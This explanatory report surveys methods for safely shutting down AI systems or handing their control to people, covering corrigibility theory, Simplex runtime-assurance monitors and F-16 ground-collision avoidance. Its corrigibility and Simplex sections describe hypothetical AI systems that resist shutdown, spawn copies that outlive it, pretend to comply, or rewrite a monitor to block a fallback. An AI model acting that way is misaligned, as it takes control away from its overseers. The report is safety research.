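# How to shut down an AI system safely or hand its control to people: general methods

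## What makes a shutdown safe

Shutting down an AI system means ending its control over its surroundings. This is simple for a chess program because nothing else depends on it. Other AI systems steer vehicles, move robot arms, send payments or start other programs, and things outside the computer come to depend on their next action. When such a system stops, a person or another machine usually has to take over the task. Engineers call this transfer of control a handover or handoff. Researchers study what condition the task must be in at that moment for the person or machine taking over to continue without harm. Aviation, automated driving, robotics and software engineering each have their own answers, and whether one method could serve them all is an open question.

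DARPA (2023), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, reported flights in which AI software from four organisations controlled the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. DARPA says the tests progressed to mock combat against a human-piloted F-16 in 2023 and 2024. If someone cut the software's output in the middle of a hard turn, the shutdown would be complete, but the aircraft would still be moving at several hundred kilometres an hour, perhaps towards the ground or the other jet. The shutdown switch was a safety measure because safety pilots were on board, ready to fly the aircraft once the AI was disengaged. The pilots had their own means of disengaging it, but according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, they never had to do so during the dogfights.

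Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, listed twenty-nine directions for technical work that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. Direction 9 is "generalizable shutdown and handoff methods". They point out that shutdown in the plain sense, a system "no longer exerting control over the environment", may be extremely unsafe in a self-driving car or an aircraft. They argue that people generally want a procedure that passes control of the situation safely to humans or to other AI systems, which makes shutdown a special case of handoff.

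One everyday comparison is an employee, Betty, who has critical duties at a company and then falls ill or stops cooperating. Her colleagues must cover for her until the company finds a replacement, which is hard if she leaves without notice. Notes on her job help only if colleagues with less context, and possibly less experience, can use them. So the company has to do most of the work before Betty leaves.

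Almost every machine already has a shutdown procedure of its own, so why want a general one? Critch and Krueger's reason is that future uses of powerful AI may carry risks that nobody can reproduce in a laboratory. People would need to know in advance that a procedure works in a setting where they have never tried it. That is a lot to ask of any safety method. As a starting point, they suggest that in any task environment one might define a safe shutdown as "entering a state from which a human controller can proceed safely". (They add that other AI systems could stand in for the human in early tests, and that an older meeting-planning assistant might supply some of the principles.)

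### Safe for whom

Critch and Krueger left this definition in words. The notation below is home-made, neither theirs nor standard, and its only use is to bring out what the definition depends on. A state $s$ is safe for a successor $h$ if

$$\Pr(\text{no serious harm up to time } T \mid \text{start in } s,\ h \text{ in control}) \;\geq\; 1-\delta .$$

The state $s$ covers everything at the moment of transfer that affects what happens next. For an aircraft, this includes height, speed, attitude and nearby traffic; for an office task, it includes the messages already sent and the payments still to clear. The successor $h$ is whoever or whatever takes control, such as a person, a team, a simple backup controller or another AI system. The formula uses the successor's actual skill, information and reaction time, which may be worse than the designers assumed. $T$ is the time over which harm counts,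 measured from the handover, and $\delta$ is the chance of serious harm that people are willing to accept, for instance one in a million. Somebody has to decide separately what counts as serious harm. A state that meets the condition is a *safe handover state* for that successor.

An invented example shows how much the outcome can depend on $h$. An aircraft is 600 metres above the ground and descending at 50 metres per second when the AI hands over control. Levelling out takes 5 seconds, during which the rate of descent falls steadily to zero, so the aircraft loses 125 metres in the manoeuvre. A pilot with a hand on the stick reacts in 2 seconds. She loses 100 metres before she starts and 125 while levelling out, which leaves her flying level at 375 metres. A pilot who has been reading a chart needs 10 seconds to understand the situation. He loses 500 metres before he starts and needs another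 125 to level out, so the aircraft hits the ground. The handover is safe with the first pilot and fatal with the second, even though the state $s$, including every instrument reading, is the same.

The problem is worse if the same pilot is sometimes quick and sometimes slow. If he needs the full 10 seconds one time in a hundred, and $\delta$ is one in a thousand, the state is unsafe for him even though he would nearly always survive it.

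$T$ also has to be long enough to include harm that is already on its way at the moment of transfer. If it is too short, an unsafe state can count as safe. With $T$ set to 5 seconds in the example, the state counts as safe no matter who takes control, even if nobody does, because nothing hits the ground within that time.

Powering a system down with no one to take over is a handover in which nobody receives control. It is safe exactly when the system is in a state that needs no one in control. A chess program is always in such a state, and a parked car more or less is. A car moving at speed needs a driver, and an automatic safe stop brings it to a state where it doesn't.

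Control theory has a stricter version of this idea. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) contains a theorem about SafeHandover, a routine that passes a moving system from one safety controller to the next. A safety controller restricts the system to commands that keep it out of danger, and its domain is the set of states from which it can do this. The handover succeeds only if the current state lies in the next controller's domain. Otherwise the routine falls back on the controller from the previous step. The theorem guarantees that a safe command is always available, whatever the next safety specification is, provided that all obstacles stand still. Within the model, this guarantee is absolute and involves no $\delta$. But it relies on knowing each controller's domain exactly, and nobody can compute the domain of a human successor, such as a tired pilot.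 For people, an honestly estimated probability is probably the best guarantee available.

A system can be in a safe state even if its task is unfinished or can no longer be finished. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions under which a robot could still reach its goal, and continuing the task. For example, a robot arm that lowers its load to the floor has removed the hazard, but the load may now lie where the arm can't pick it up again.

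### Four questions behind the off switch

Talk of an "off switch" conflates four questions: whether the system will comply with an order to stop, whether anyone can actually stop it, who may give the order, and what state things are left in afterward.

Compliance is the question AI safety researchers have written about most, under the name *corrigibility*. A corrigible system accepts correction or shutdown and does not work against it. Critch and Krueger treat corrigibility as a separate research direction, alongside one on handover. They write that when safe shutdown procedures are already designed and ready to run, a corrigible system will not try to prevent its operators from using them. This description assumes that a safe procedure already exists. Without one, a compliant system can still be dangerous to shut down. For example, if a flight computer disengages on command halfway through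 a dive, the aircraft may be lost.

A system may be willing to shut down but unable to, for example because it earlier started other agents that keep running. For this reason, *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) separates the decision to obey from the shutdown itself. A shutdown can also happen without the system's obedience, as when someone unplugs a robot regardless of what its software would have decided. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that disconnecting a model works well when it runs on known infrastructure. But if the activity spans several systems and organisations, or other people have already acted on the model's output, switching off the original system may help without ending the process.

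Even for a single machine, no one rule settles who should have the authority to order a shutdown. Critch and Krueger suggest that some systems should perhaps stop only when all their overseers agree, while others should stop when any one overseer orders it. They warn that if an AI system managing a city's power grid defers to one person's decision to shut it down, many people may suffer or die. They also warn that when society depends heavily on a system, people could abuse the power to threaten its shutdown. They see these risks as a general reason not to build AI systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

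Some evidence suggests that capacity and authority fail separately. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study, examined 1,213 incidents of harm from the AI Incident Database and found that in roughly eighty percent of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, informational and economic harms mostly involved a lack of legal authority, in that someone could have intervened but no one was clearly authorized to. Physical harms and incidents involving agentic systems (those that plan and act with little supervision) mostly involved a lack of technical means. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figures are rough.

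From here on, this report deals mainly with the condition a system is in after it stops. Laws address this question less than the others. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state. He gives the example of a process plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release of material it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to carry out the shutdown steps in order.

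*ARC-2* (2026), a proposal on regulatory compliance for AI systems, sets out a sequence for handing over control of a machine or stopping it. According to the proposal, rules tend to treat withdrawing a system's authority and physically stopping it as the same event. In its sequence, the machine first slows down and narrows what it does. It then brings the current action to a safe intermediate point, such as returning a patient to a support or lowering a load to the ground. After that, it requests a qualified operator and reports its current state, the reason for the request and what the handover requires. If no operator takes over within the time limit, the machine makes a controlled stop. An immediate emergency stop, whatever the task, is reserved for breaches of hard safety limits.

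This sequence is sensible, but its weak point is that it relies on the AI system to put the load down. Critch and Krueger want shutdown procedures partly for cases in which a system has begun to malfunction, and a malfunctioning controller is a poor choice for steering towards safety. In those cases a *fallback*, such as a simpler controller, has to take over, and the state at the moment of the switch has to be safe for the fallback.

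Aviation regulators have handled most of these questions one by one for years. The US rule on autopilots in large aeroplanes, eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, requires a quick-disengagement control on each pilot's control wheel. It also requires the designer to assess what happens if the autopilot fails to disengage on command. The rule does not address compliance, since an ordinary autopilot does not weigh whether to obey. In normal conditions, disengaging must not disturb the flight path more than slightly, and any action the crew must take has to be "well within their capabilities". In rare or abnormal conditions, the disturbance may be larger and may involve non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not require "exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength". Both pilots must also get a visual and audible warning once the autopilot has disengaged.

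In effect, the regulators have fixed $h$. The successor is an ordinary pilot on an ordinary day, and the aircraft has to be safe for that pilot, even if a test pilot could handle worse. Accidents and near misses prompted the concern. EASA's *NPA No 18-2006* (2006), a proposal from the European aviation safety agency, traces the European version of the rule to a 1994 accident at Nagoya, in which conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot left the aircraft out of trim. (Trim is the setting that holds the nose at a given angle without constant force from the pilot.) A pilot who takes over an aircraft in that condition immediately has to push or pull on the controls to keep the nose at the right angle. FlightGlobal reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration also counted four business-jet incidents, involving autopilot disconnection or improper pilot procedures, that could as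 easily have been accidents.

### Where a working method may fail

In presenting their proposal, Critch and Krueger warn that a handover method that works for today's systems may create a false sense of security if people assume it will also work for more powerful ones. For example, a good general way for one AI system to pass control to one person, as from a self-driving car to its driver, might still fail for an automated air traffic control system. There, a room full of controllers would have to divide the aircraft among themselves and agree on what each will do. In the notation above, $h$ is now a group, and a group of competent people who haven't yet decided who does what may be a worse successor than any one of them would be for a smaller task.

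The simplest shutdown procedure is to suspend the system's activity and power it down. This works for many simple AI systems, but it would fail for a powerful misaligned system that had launched copies of itself before the shutdown order, because the copies would keep acting. A long record of success with simple systems would not reveal this problem, and might make people less likely to look for it.

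*Physical AI* closes the discussion with a remark by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) saw a chief source of danger in the fact that "man and machine operate on two distinct time scales". He added that the same kind of problem arises whenever two "control operators" of very different speed act together, whichever is faster. A handover has this problem, and it is harder because the slower operator has to take over from the faster one while the situation keeps changing between the alarm and the moment the person reaches the controls. This is why *Physical AI* asks for a limit on the handover delay, and why a system designed to hand over in a safe state has to aim for one that will still be safe seconds or minutes later.

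Wiener also saw that how quickly people can stop a machine depends partly on the information they have. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, people who have every means of stopping a fast machine "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener's example of a slower process is a bottle factory set to maximise output. Its owner has months to act and can stop production at any time, but he learns half a year too late that he should have stopped, and goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles.

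## Why general methods were slow to appear

When Critch and Krueger proposed general handover methods in 2020, they wrote that there had "not been much technical work" on strategies that would carry over from one AI system to another. Most of the research they could cite was narrower. In robotics, a "safe handover" typically meant a robot passing a physical object to a person, and one study found that humanlike gaze cues from the robot improve the timing. For drones, they quoted a warning that poor integration of people and machines might hold the technology back more than engineering difficulties would.

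Three years later, Carey and Everitt wrote that how to define shutdown had received only "limited attention". They cited a single paper that had addressed it, a 2016 study of death in idealised agents that Everitt had co-written.

This is less true now of software agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In 2026 researchers published many papers on stopping and resuming them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sorted 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between sessions, including open commitments, permissions and login credentials. The works concentrate more on storing and retrieving this information than on recovering it after something goes wrong or giving it up, both of which a successor needs. Ding and colleagues say their collection has a limited scope and is not a full census, so it is better evidence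 that an imbalance exists than of how large it is. There is still no method that would work for an email agent, a car and a power grid alike.

### What alignment researchers studied instead

Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, have written a good deal about shutdown. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, splits the subject into two parts. The first is to specify a goal that really means "suspend yourself safely to disk", perhaps including safely abandoning plans in progress, and that the system cannot satisfy while leaving a hidden copy of itself running. The second is to build a system that switches to this goal when someone presses a button, without trying to cause or prevent the press. Nearly all of the best-known theoretical work is about the second part.

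Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the switch its standard mathematical form. Their agent takes an action $a_1$, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then acts once more. The programmers supply two utility functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes: $U_N$ for normal work and $U_S$ for shutdown. The agent maximises some combination of them. If shutdown scores too low compared with working, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it scores too high, the agent gains by getting itself shut down, and might do deliberate harm until someone presses the button. A technique called utility indifference balances the two:

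$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};a_1]$$

The term $f(a_1)$ compensates the agent for a shutdown, so that it has the same expected utility as if it had carried on. The agent therefore has no reason to give up utility to make a press of the shutdown button more or less likely, and it still shuts down when the button is pressed.

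The same term also removes any reason to prepare for shutdown. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent starts a construction project and writes the software that will control the heavy machinery. With invented numbers, software that brings the machines to a safe halt on shutdown might have a normal score of 10 and a shutdown score of 0. Software without this feature is slightly quicker to write, so its normal score is 10.1, but its shutdown score is −1000 because the machines keep moving. If the shutdown button is pressed, the safe software yields $0 + (10 - 0) = 10$ and the unsafe software yields $-1000 + (10.1 + 1000) = 10.1$, so the agent writes the unsafe software. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however large the harm.

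This is a serious defect for handover, since much of the preparation has to happen before anyone gives the order to stop. But Carey and Everitt report that a later variant of the formula, causal indifference, does give an agent reason to prepare.

The formula can also give the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever things turn out badly. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, its expected score rises to 10, because the score depends only on the cases in which the button stays unpressed, and those are all heads. The agent's successor would then tend to receive the task in its worst states.

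Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have a suitable $U_S$. In a footnote, they call this assumption unrealistic and say that defining safe shutdown behaviour is "a difficult problem in its own right". Near the end, they return to the building site and ask whether the agent should stop controlling all its machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or take apart everything it has started, which might keep parts of it running for hours or days. They leave the choice open. They studied the button as a small model of correction in general and say they did not expect anyone to attach one to a real agent.

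In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied systems that learn from rewards by trial and error. Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for a larger reward, fetch boxes from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Those trips earn nothing, so the robot learns to prefer staying indoors, although its owners still want the boxes fetched. Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to temporarily impose an *interruption policy*, a separate rule for choosing actions, and to have the system learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

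They prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already meets this standard in the long run, as long as interruptions still let it explore enough. Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value as if the best available action will come next, whether or not the agent takes it. Forced actions therefore do not bias the estimate. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that the agent does take next, so interruptions bias its estimates, but a small change to the update rule fixes this.

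The condition in which an interruption leaves things depends on the interruption policy, which the designers supply. It might make a robot step back from a cliff or simply stop moving. The definition of safe interruptibility covers any interruption policy, good or bad. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no stop can do permanent damage. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that their approach doesn't cover preparing for an interruption. If an agent knows that one is coming, say every night at 2 a.m., people would want it to arrange its current tasks so that the pause does little harm. They write that this "may require a completely different solution". An agent that never expects to be interrupted has no reason to make such preparations.

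In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a robot would leave its off switch working. The robot in their model is designed to satisfy the human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the robot's three options: act at once for an unknown payoff $u$, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait and let the human decide. A rational human allows the action when $u$ is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)]$. Suppose $u$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is then worth −2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6, so the robot does best by leaving the decision to the human.

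The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. With a less rational human, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants.

The payoff for being off is 0 by assumption. This doesn't affect a single decision, because only the differences between payoffs matter, but it leaves out how bad the stopped state is. Suppose that switching the robot off halfway through a task has a payoff of −30 and letting it finish has a payoff of −20. The robot defers to the human and the switch works, but a rational human won't use it because stopping would do more harm than letting the robot finish. Carey and Everitt later included a condition called caution in their definition of control, partly to exclude systems that become indispensable in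 this way.

More recently, the philosopher Elliott Thornley has defined the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The definition does not cover the condition in which the task is left. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes his proposed solution, an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent may prefer a good ten-minute run to a bad one, but it has no preference between any ten-minute run and any twenty-minute run. Shutdown makes a run shorter, so the agent has nothing to gain by resisting it.

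Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents towards this in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. The reward shrank when an agent kept choosing runs of the same length, which pushed it to spread its choices evenly over the available lengths. The agents scored close to the maximum for both evenness and usefulness at their task.

In the formal version, the world ends when the run ends, so nothing is left after shutdown for a successor to inherit. Still, Thornley's approach seems to leave more room for handover than utility indifference does. The agent keeps its preferences among runs of equal length, so a designer could in principle reward it more for ending a run with the load on the floor than with the load in mid-air. Someone would first have to define a good ending for each task.

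### Possible reasons for the gap

None of these researchers set out to explain why handover received so little attention, but some of their remarks suggest reasons.

Alignment researchers saw compliance as the more basic problem. Soares and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that a failure to produce corrigible agents seems reason enough to give up on a project, and they take $U_S$ as given "for simplicity". This explains the choices of a fairly small research community, but not why robotics and software engineers, who mostly had no reason to worry about machines resisting them, didn't produce a general method either.

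For engineers, a likelier reason is that each industry could manage with its own procedure. Critch and Krueger state that custom procedures are nearly universal. They don't say that this is why general work is scarce, but it is a natural inference. A company that makes autopilots needs a handover that suits pilots and satisfies aviation regulators. It earns nothing extra if the same method also works for a payment system.

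The models and simulations that theorists use may also have hidden the problem, though this too is an inference from how they are built. In the model of Soares and colleagues, nothing happens after the agent's second action. The off-switch game ends when the human decides, and in Thornley's formal setting the world ends with the run. A researcher who works with such models never sees what happens after the software stops, such as a crane still swinging. Orseau and Armstrong's agents do carry on after an interruption, but control returns to the same agent, which needs no briefing. To study handover, an experimenter would have to keep the simulation running after the agent leaves and put a different controller in charge.

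Testing becomes expensive if the controller is a person. Critch and Krueger come close to giving this as a reason why general methods were slow to appear. They write that general handover procedures may require better models of human cognition, because some situations will be too complex for a person to reason about or will trigger particular human biases. They suggest using other AI systems as stand-ins during early development, explicitly to save money. They add that a company with access to the model of people used in a safety test could tune its product specifically to pass it, and that someone could use the same model to manipulate people.

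Finally, there is no common measure of how safe a handover was. A carmaker can count collisions and a bank can count failed payments, but neither count is much use for judging the other's handovers. No source gives this as the reason general methods were slow to appear, but two show the difficulty. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their condition of caution depends on the human's true utility function. Designers who knew that function could build a system to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. Ding and colleagues had to propose a new evaluation for persistent agents, still only a pilot, because a score for answer quality does not measure whether an agent can repair or give up what it has stored.

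The lack of a measure for comparing results across tasks is probably the most important of these reasons. Better simulations and better models of people would help, but without such a measure, nobody could tell whether a method was general.

### Does compliance have to come first?

There is a good argument that researchers were right to put off work on handover until someone knows how to make capable systems comply. An agent pursuing almost any goal will usually achieve more of it by continuing to run. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A sufficiently capable system might therefore disable its off switch, talk its operators out of using it or build another system without one. A handover procedure would be of little use against such a system, because the system would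 never start it or would only pretend to follow it.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes Turner and colleagues' well-known mathematical argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown. One objection is that feasible technical solutions might remove the threat. Another is that the argument describes how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values, which reveals little about how it would behave with the values it has. These objections weaken the case that AI systems resist shutdown by default, but they do not show that capable systems will comply.

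But suppose that compliance were solved completely. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) consider AI systems whose goal is to be shut down. If such a system escaped human control, it would turn itself off rather than harm anyone. They argue that shutdown is an easier goal to define than the plausible alternatives. Soares and colleagues found it hard to define, but both may be right. Even if shutdown is hard to define, it is surely easier to define than human welfare. It is also easier to say when a program has stopped than when a building site is safe to leave.

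Conitzer develops the same idea and wants the system to shut down "gracefully and quickly", with little effect on the world. Because "gracefully" is hard to define precisely, he would also put the system in a deliberately weak sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with a simple shutdown button just outside. A system with any dangerous ability should then be able to escape the sandbox and reach the button.

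A system like this would try to shut itself down and would comply perfectly with shutdown, but its shutdown could still cause a disaster. Conitzer describes a case in which the sandbox holds for a long time and people come to depend on the system, perhaps for their survival, before it works out how to reach the button. People might go back to an earlier, less capable system if the damage is not too immediate. But if a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, made the escape possible, the earlier system may be able to shut itself down too.

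The two problems also affect each other, so it is risky to leave handover until later. Utility indifference removes a system's reason to resist shutdown, but also its reason to prepare for it. If stopping a system does more harm than letting it run, sensible operators will not give the order, however obedient the system is. Engineers can also do some of the work without the AI system's cooperation, such as building and testing a fallback controller.

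## Switching to a simpler controller: the Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a well-established way in control engineering to build a fallback that needs no cooperation from the system it replaces. A capable but unverified controller runs the machine while a simple, verified one stands by. A monitor checks the machine's state at short intervals and switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the set of states from which that controller can recover. The states in this *recoverable set* are the safe handover states when the successor is the simple controller.

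The idea grew out of work on industrial computing in the 1990s, including the report *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). The best-known account is Lui Sha's paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), which questioned the common belief that software becomes more robust when it contains several differently built versions of the same function. Sha proposed using a simple component to keep a complex one in check.

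Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that must sort a list correctly and should ideally do it fast. Suppose engineers have verified a slow method, bubble sort, but cannot verify a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list without adding, deleting or changing any items, then run a short check that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that this holds even if the fast sorter is a person.

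It is often impossible to tell whether a command to a machine is correct, so the monitor checks where the command would take the machine and rejects the command if the backup controller could not recover from there. This protects against any command the complex controller might issue, whether it results from a bug or a deliberate attempt to do harm.

Engineers still have to verify that the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup, that the backup always runs on time, and that it works despite the faults they have planned for. An AI system that could rewrite the monitor's code could prevent the switch to the backup.

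### One cycle of the loop

Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, described the flow of information through the architecture. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, gave a precise test for switching. Together, they make up the following cycle:

1. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, and software turns the readings into an estimate of the current state.
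2. The complex controller and the backup each work out a command from this estimate.
3. The monitor calculates which states the machine could reach before the next check if it followed the complex controller's command.
4. If all these states are within the safety limits, and the machine is certain to be in the recoverable set at the next check, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise it hands control to the backup.
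5. The machine carries out the chosen command, the software records it for use in the next estimate, and the cycle starts again.

If the machine starts in a recoverable state, it will be in one at every later check, because the monitor switches to the simpler controller before the complex one can take the machine out of the recoverable states. Yang and colleagues prove this by induction over the intervals between checks.

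An early demonstration used an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on a cart that moves along a track. Developers could upload untested control software while the cart was running without worrying that the rod would fall. The monitor used the new software only while the rod's angle and the cart's position stayed within a range smaller than the one from which the rod could be saved. Crenshaw also lists a model submarine and an F-16 controller among the case studies.

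Large aircraft use a similar arrangement. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states that the secondary controller can stabilise. Engineers now use the term *runtime assurance* for methods that check a system's behaviour while it runs and intervene when necessary. The standards body ASTM International has published a standard practice, F3269, for using these methods in aircraft.

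### Computing the recoverable set

The calculation is easiest for a linear system, in which the state changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the current state and the command:

$$\dot{x}=Ax+Bu$$

Here $x$ is a list of numbers such as position and speed, $u$ is the command, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the machine. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) sets out the method, part of which comes from a 1999 paper by Seto and Sha.

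The designers first choose a backup control law, $u=Kx$, that returns the machine to a resting point at $x=0$. Under this law, the machine follows $\dot{x}=A_m x$, where $A_m=A+BK$. The designers then write each safety limit in the form $a_i^{\top}x\leq 1$. For example, a limit of 2 metres on a position $p$ becomes $p/2\leq 1$.

Next they need a *Lyapunov function*, a function $V$ that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the machine moves under the backup's control. It works like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. For a linear system, the designers can use

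$$V(x)=x^{\top}Px,\qquad PA_m+A_m^{\top}P=-Q,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are positive definite matrices, which means that $x^{\top}Px$ and $x^{\top}Qx$ are positive for every $x$ other than zero. The equation on the right makes $V$ fall at the rate $x^{\top}Qx$. Since $V$ can only fall, a machine that starts with $V\leq 1$ stays in that region for as long as the backup is in control. The region is an ellipse when the state has two numbers and an ellipsoid when it has more. It fits inside the safety limits exactly when

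$$a_i^{\top}P^{-1}a_i\leq 1\quad\text{for every limit } i.$$

A computer can then search for the matrix $P$ that meets these conditions and gives the largest ellipsoid.

As an invented example, take a cart that must stay within 1 metre of the centre of a track and move no faster than 1 metre per second. If its position is $p$ and its velocity is $v$, the backup applies an acceleration of $-p-v$, which pulls the cart towards the centre and damps its motion. One suitable Lyapunov function is

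$$V=1.8p^2+1.2pv+1.2v^2,$$

which falls at the rate $1.2(p^2+v^2)$. The ellipse $V\leq 1$ just touches the speed limit, so it is the largest of its shape that fits.

Suppose the cart is 0.7 metres to the right of the centre and moving left at 0.7 metres per second. Then $V$ is 0.88, and the backup can safely take over. If the cart is in the same place but moving right at the same speed, $V$ is 2.06, which is well outside the ellipse. The backup would still keep the cart from overshooting, because the cart would turn back at 0.90 metres. The ellipse is a cautious estimate of the recoverable set, so a monitor that relies on it will sometimes switch when it doesn't need to. But if the cart were at 0.9 metres and moving right at 0.9 metres per second, it would overshoot to 1.15 metres even with the backup in control.

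Wang and colleagues reduce this limitation by preparing several backups, each with its own ellipsoid. The complex controller may then operate within any of these ellipsoids, and the monitor selects a backup whose ellipsoid contains the current state.

Many machines never settle at a resting point. One example in the paper by Yang and colleagues is a water tank whose level keeps rising and falling as a pump and a valve switch on and off. For such systems they use a *barrier certificate*, a function that is positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at the start, and unable to rise above zero as the system moves. The system can therefore never reach an unsafe state, even if it never comes to rest.

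### Why the switch must come early

A car travelling at 30 metres per second, about 108 kilometres an hour, approaches a stationary obstacle. The backup is an automatic brake that slows the car by 6 metres per second every second. At speed $v$, with deceleration $a$ and a delay of $\tau$ before braking begins, the car needs a gap of

$$d=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

If the brake acts at once, the gap is $900/12=75$ metres. A car 70 metres from the obstacle hasn't hit anything yet, but the automatic brake can no longer prevent a collision. If the monitor waited until the safety limit was breached, it would always act too late.

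Switching at 75 metres is still too late if the monitor checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks every tenth of a second, and the complex controller might accelerate the car by 3 metres per second every second. By the next check the car could have covered 3 metres and reached 30.3 metres per second, and it would then need 76.5 metres to stop. So the monitor has to switch whenever it finds a gap of less than about 79.5 metres. Yang and colleagues call a state that requires this a *switching state*. The backup could still recover from it, but the complex controller might take the machine out of the recoverable set before the next check. They put no time limit on recovery, because nobody knows in general how long a backup will need to overcome a machine's momentum.

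Now replace the automatic brake with a person who takes 2.5 seconds to react. The car covers 75 metres before braking begins and another 75 while slowing down, so the driver needs 150 metres. If the system hands over at 75 metres, the driver's foot reaches the pedal just as the car reaches the obstacle, still at full speed. As with the two pilots in the descending aircraft, what counts as safe depends on who takes over. (The 2.5 seconds is only an assumption, and real drivers vary a good deal.)

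A fast backup can also give a person who reacts slowly time to take over safely. Once the automatic brake has stopped the car short of the obstacle, a driver who was reading can take a minute to resume control without hitting it, although the car may be stopped in a lane with moving traffic.

The monitor needs a further margin because no machine matches its model exactly. Wang and colleagues shrink the ellipsoid by the most that the real machine could deviate from the ideal one after the switch. But each extra margin leaves fewer states in which the complex controller can do useful work. A monitor that always chose the backup would be safe, but it would make the complex controller pointless.

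Much current research aims to enlarge the recoverable set without slowing the monitor down. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) groups existing methods by when they do the hard calculations. Some work out simple switching formulas in advance, and some store a fixed approximation of the set. Others check each proposed command while the machine is running, and in one version the machine falls back on a stored safe plan if the check takes too long. The backup also uses computing time, and *Safe Controller Synthesis using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) gives a method for designing several backups that update their commands at different intervals, with a rule for switching between them when computing resources are limited.

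### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies a similar principle to a human pilot. The pilot is the capable controller that nobody can verify, and the backup is software that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Defence Blog reports that the system runs in the background and needs no action from the pilot, who can override it.

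The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it saved two pilots within four months. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*), while Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots (*Auto GCAS*). The laboratory also says that three-quarters of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of these.

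The counts of saves come from the system's developers, and they don't show how often the system fails because they leave out the times when it acted needlessly or too late. Still, some of the saves are hard to attribute to anything but the system. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit described a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration, so he could not have responded to an alarm asking him to take control. The system flew the aircraft away from the ground.

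The timing of the switch matters here too. According to Air Combat Command, the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Pulling up earlier would leave more room for error but would also interfere with the low flying that fighter pilots have to do.

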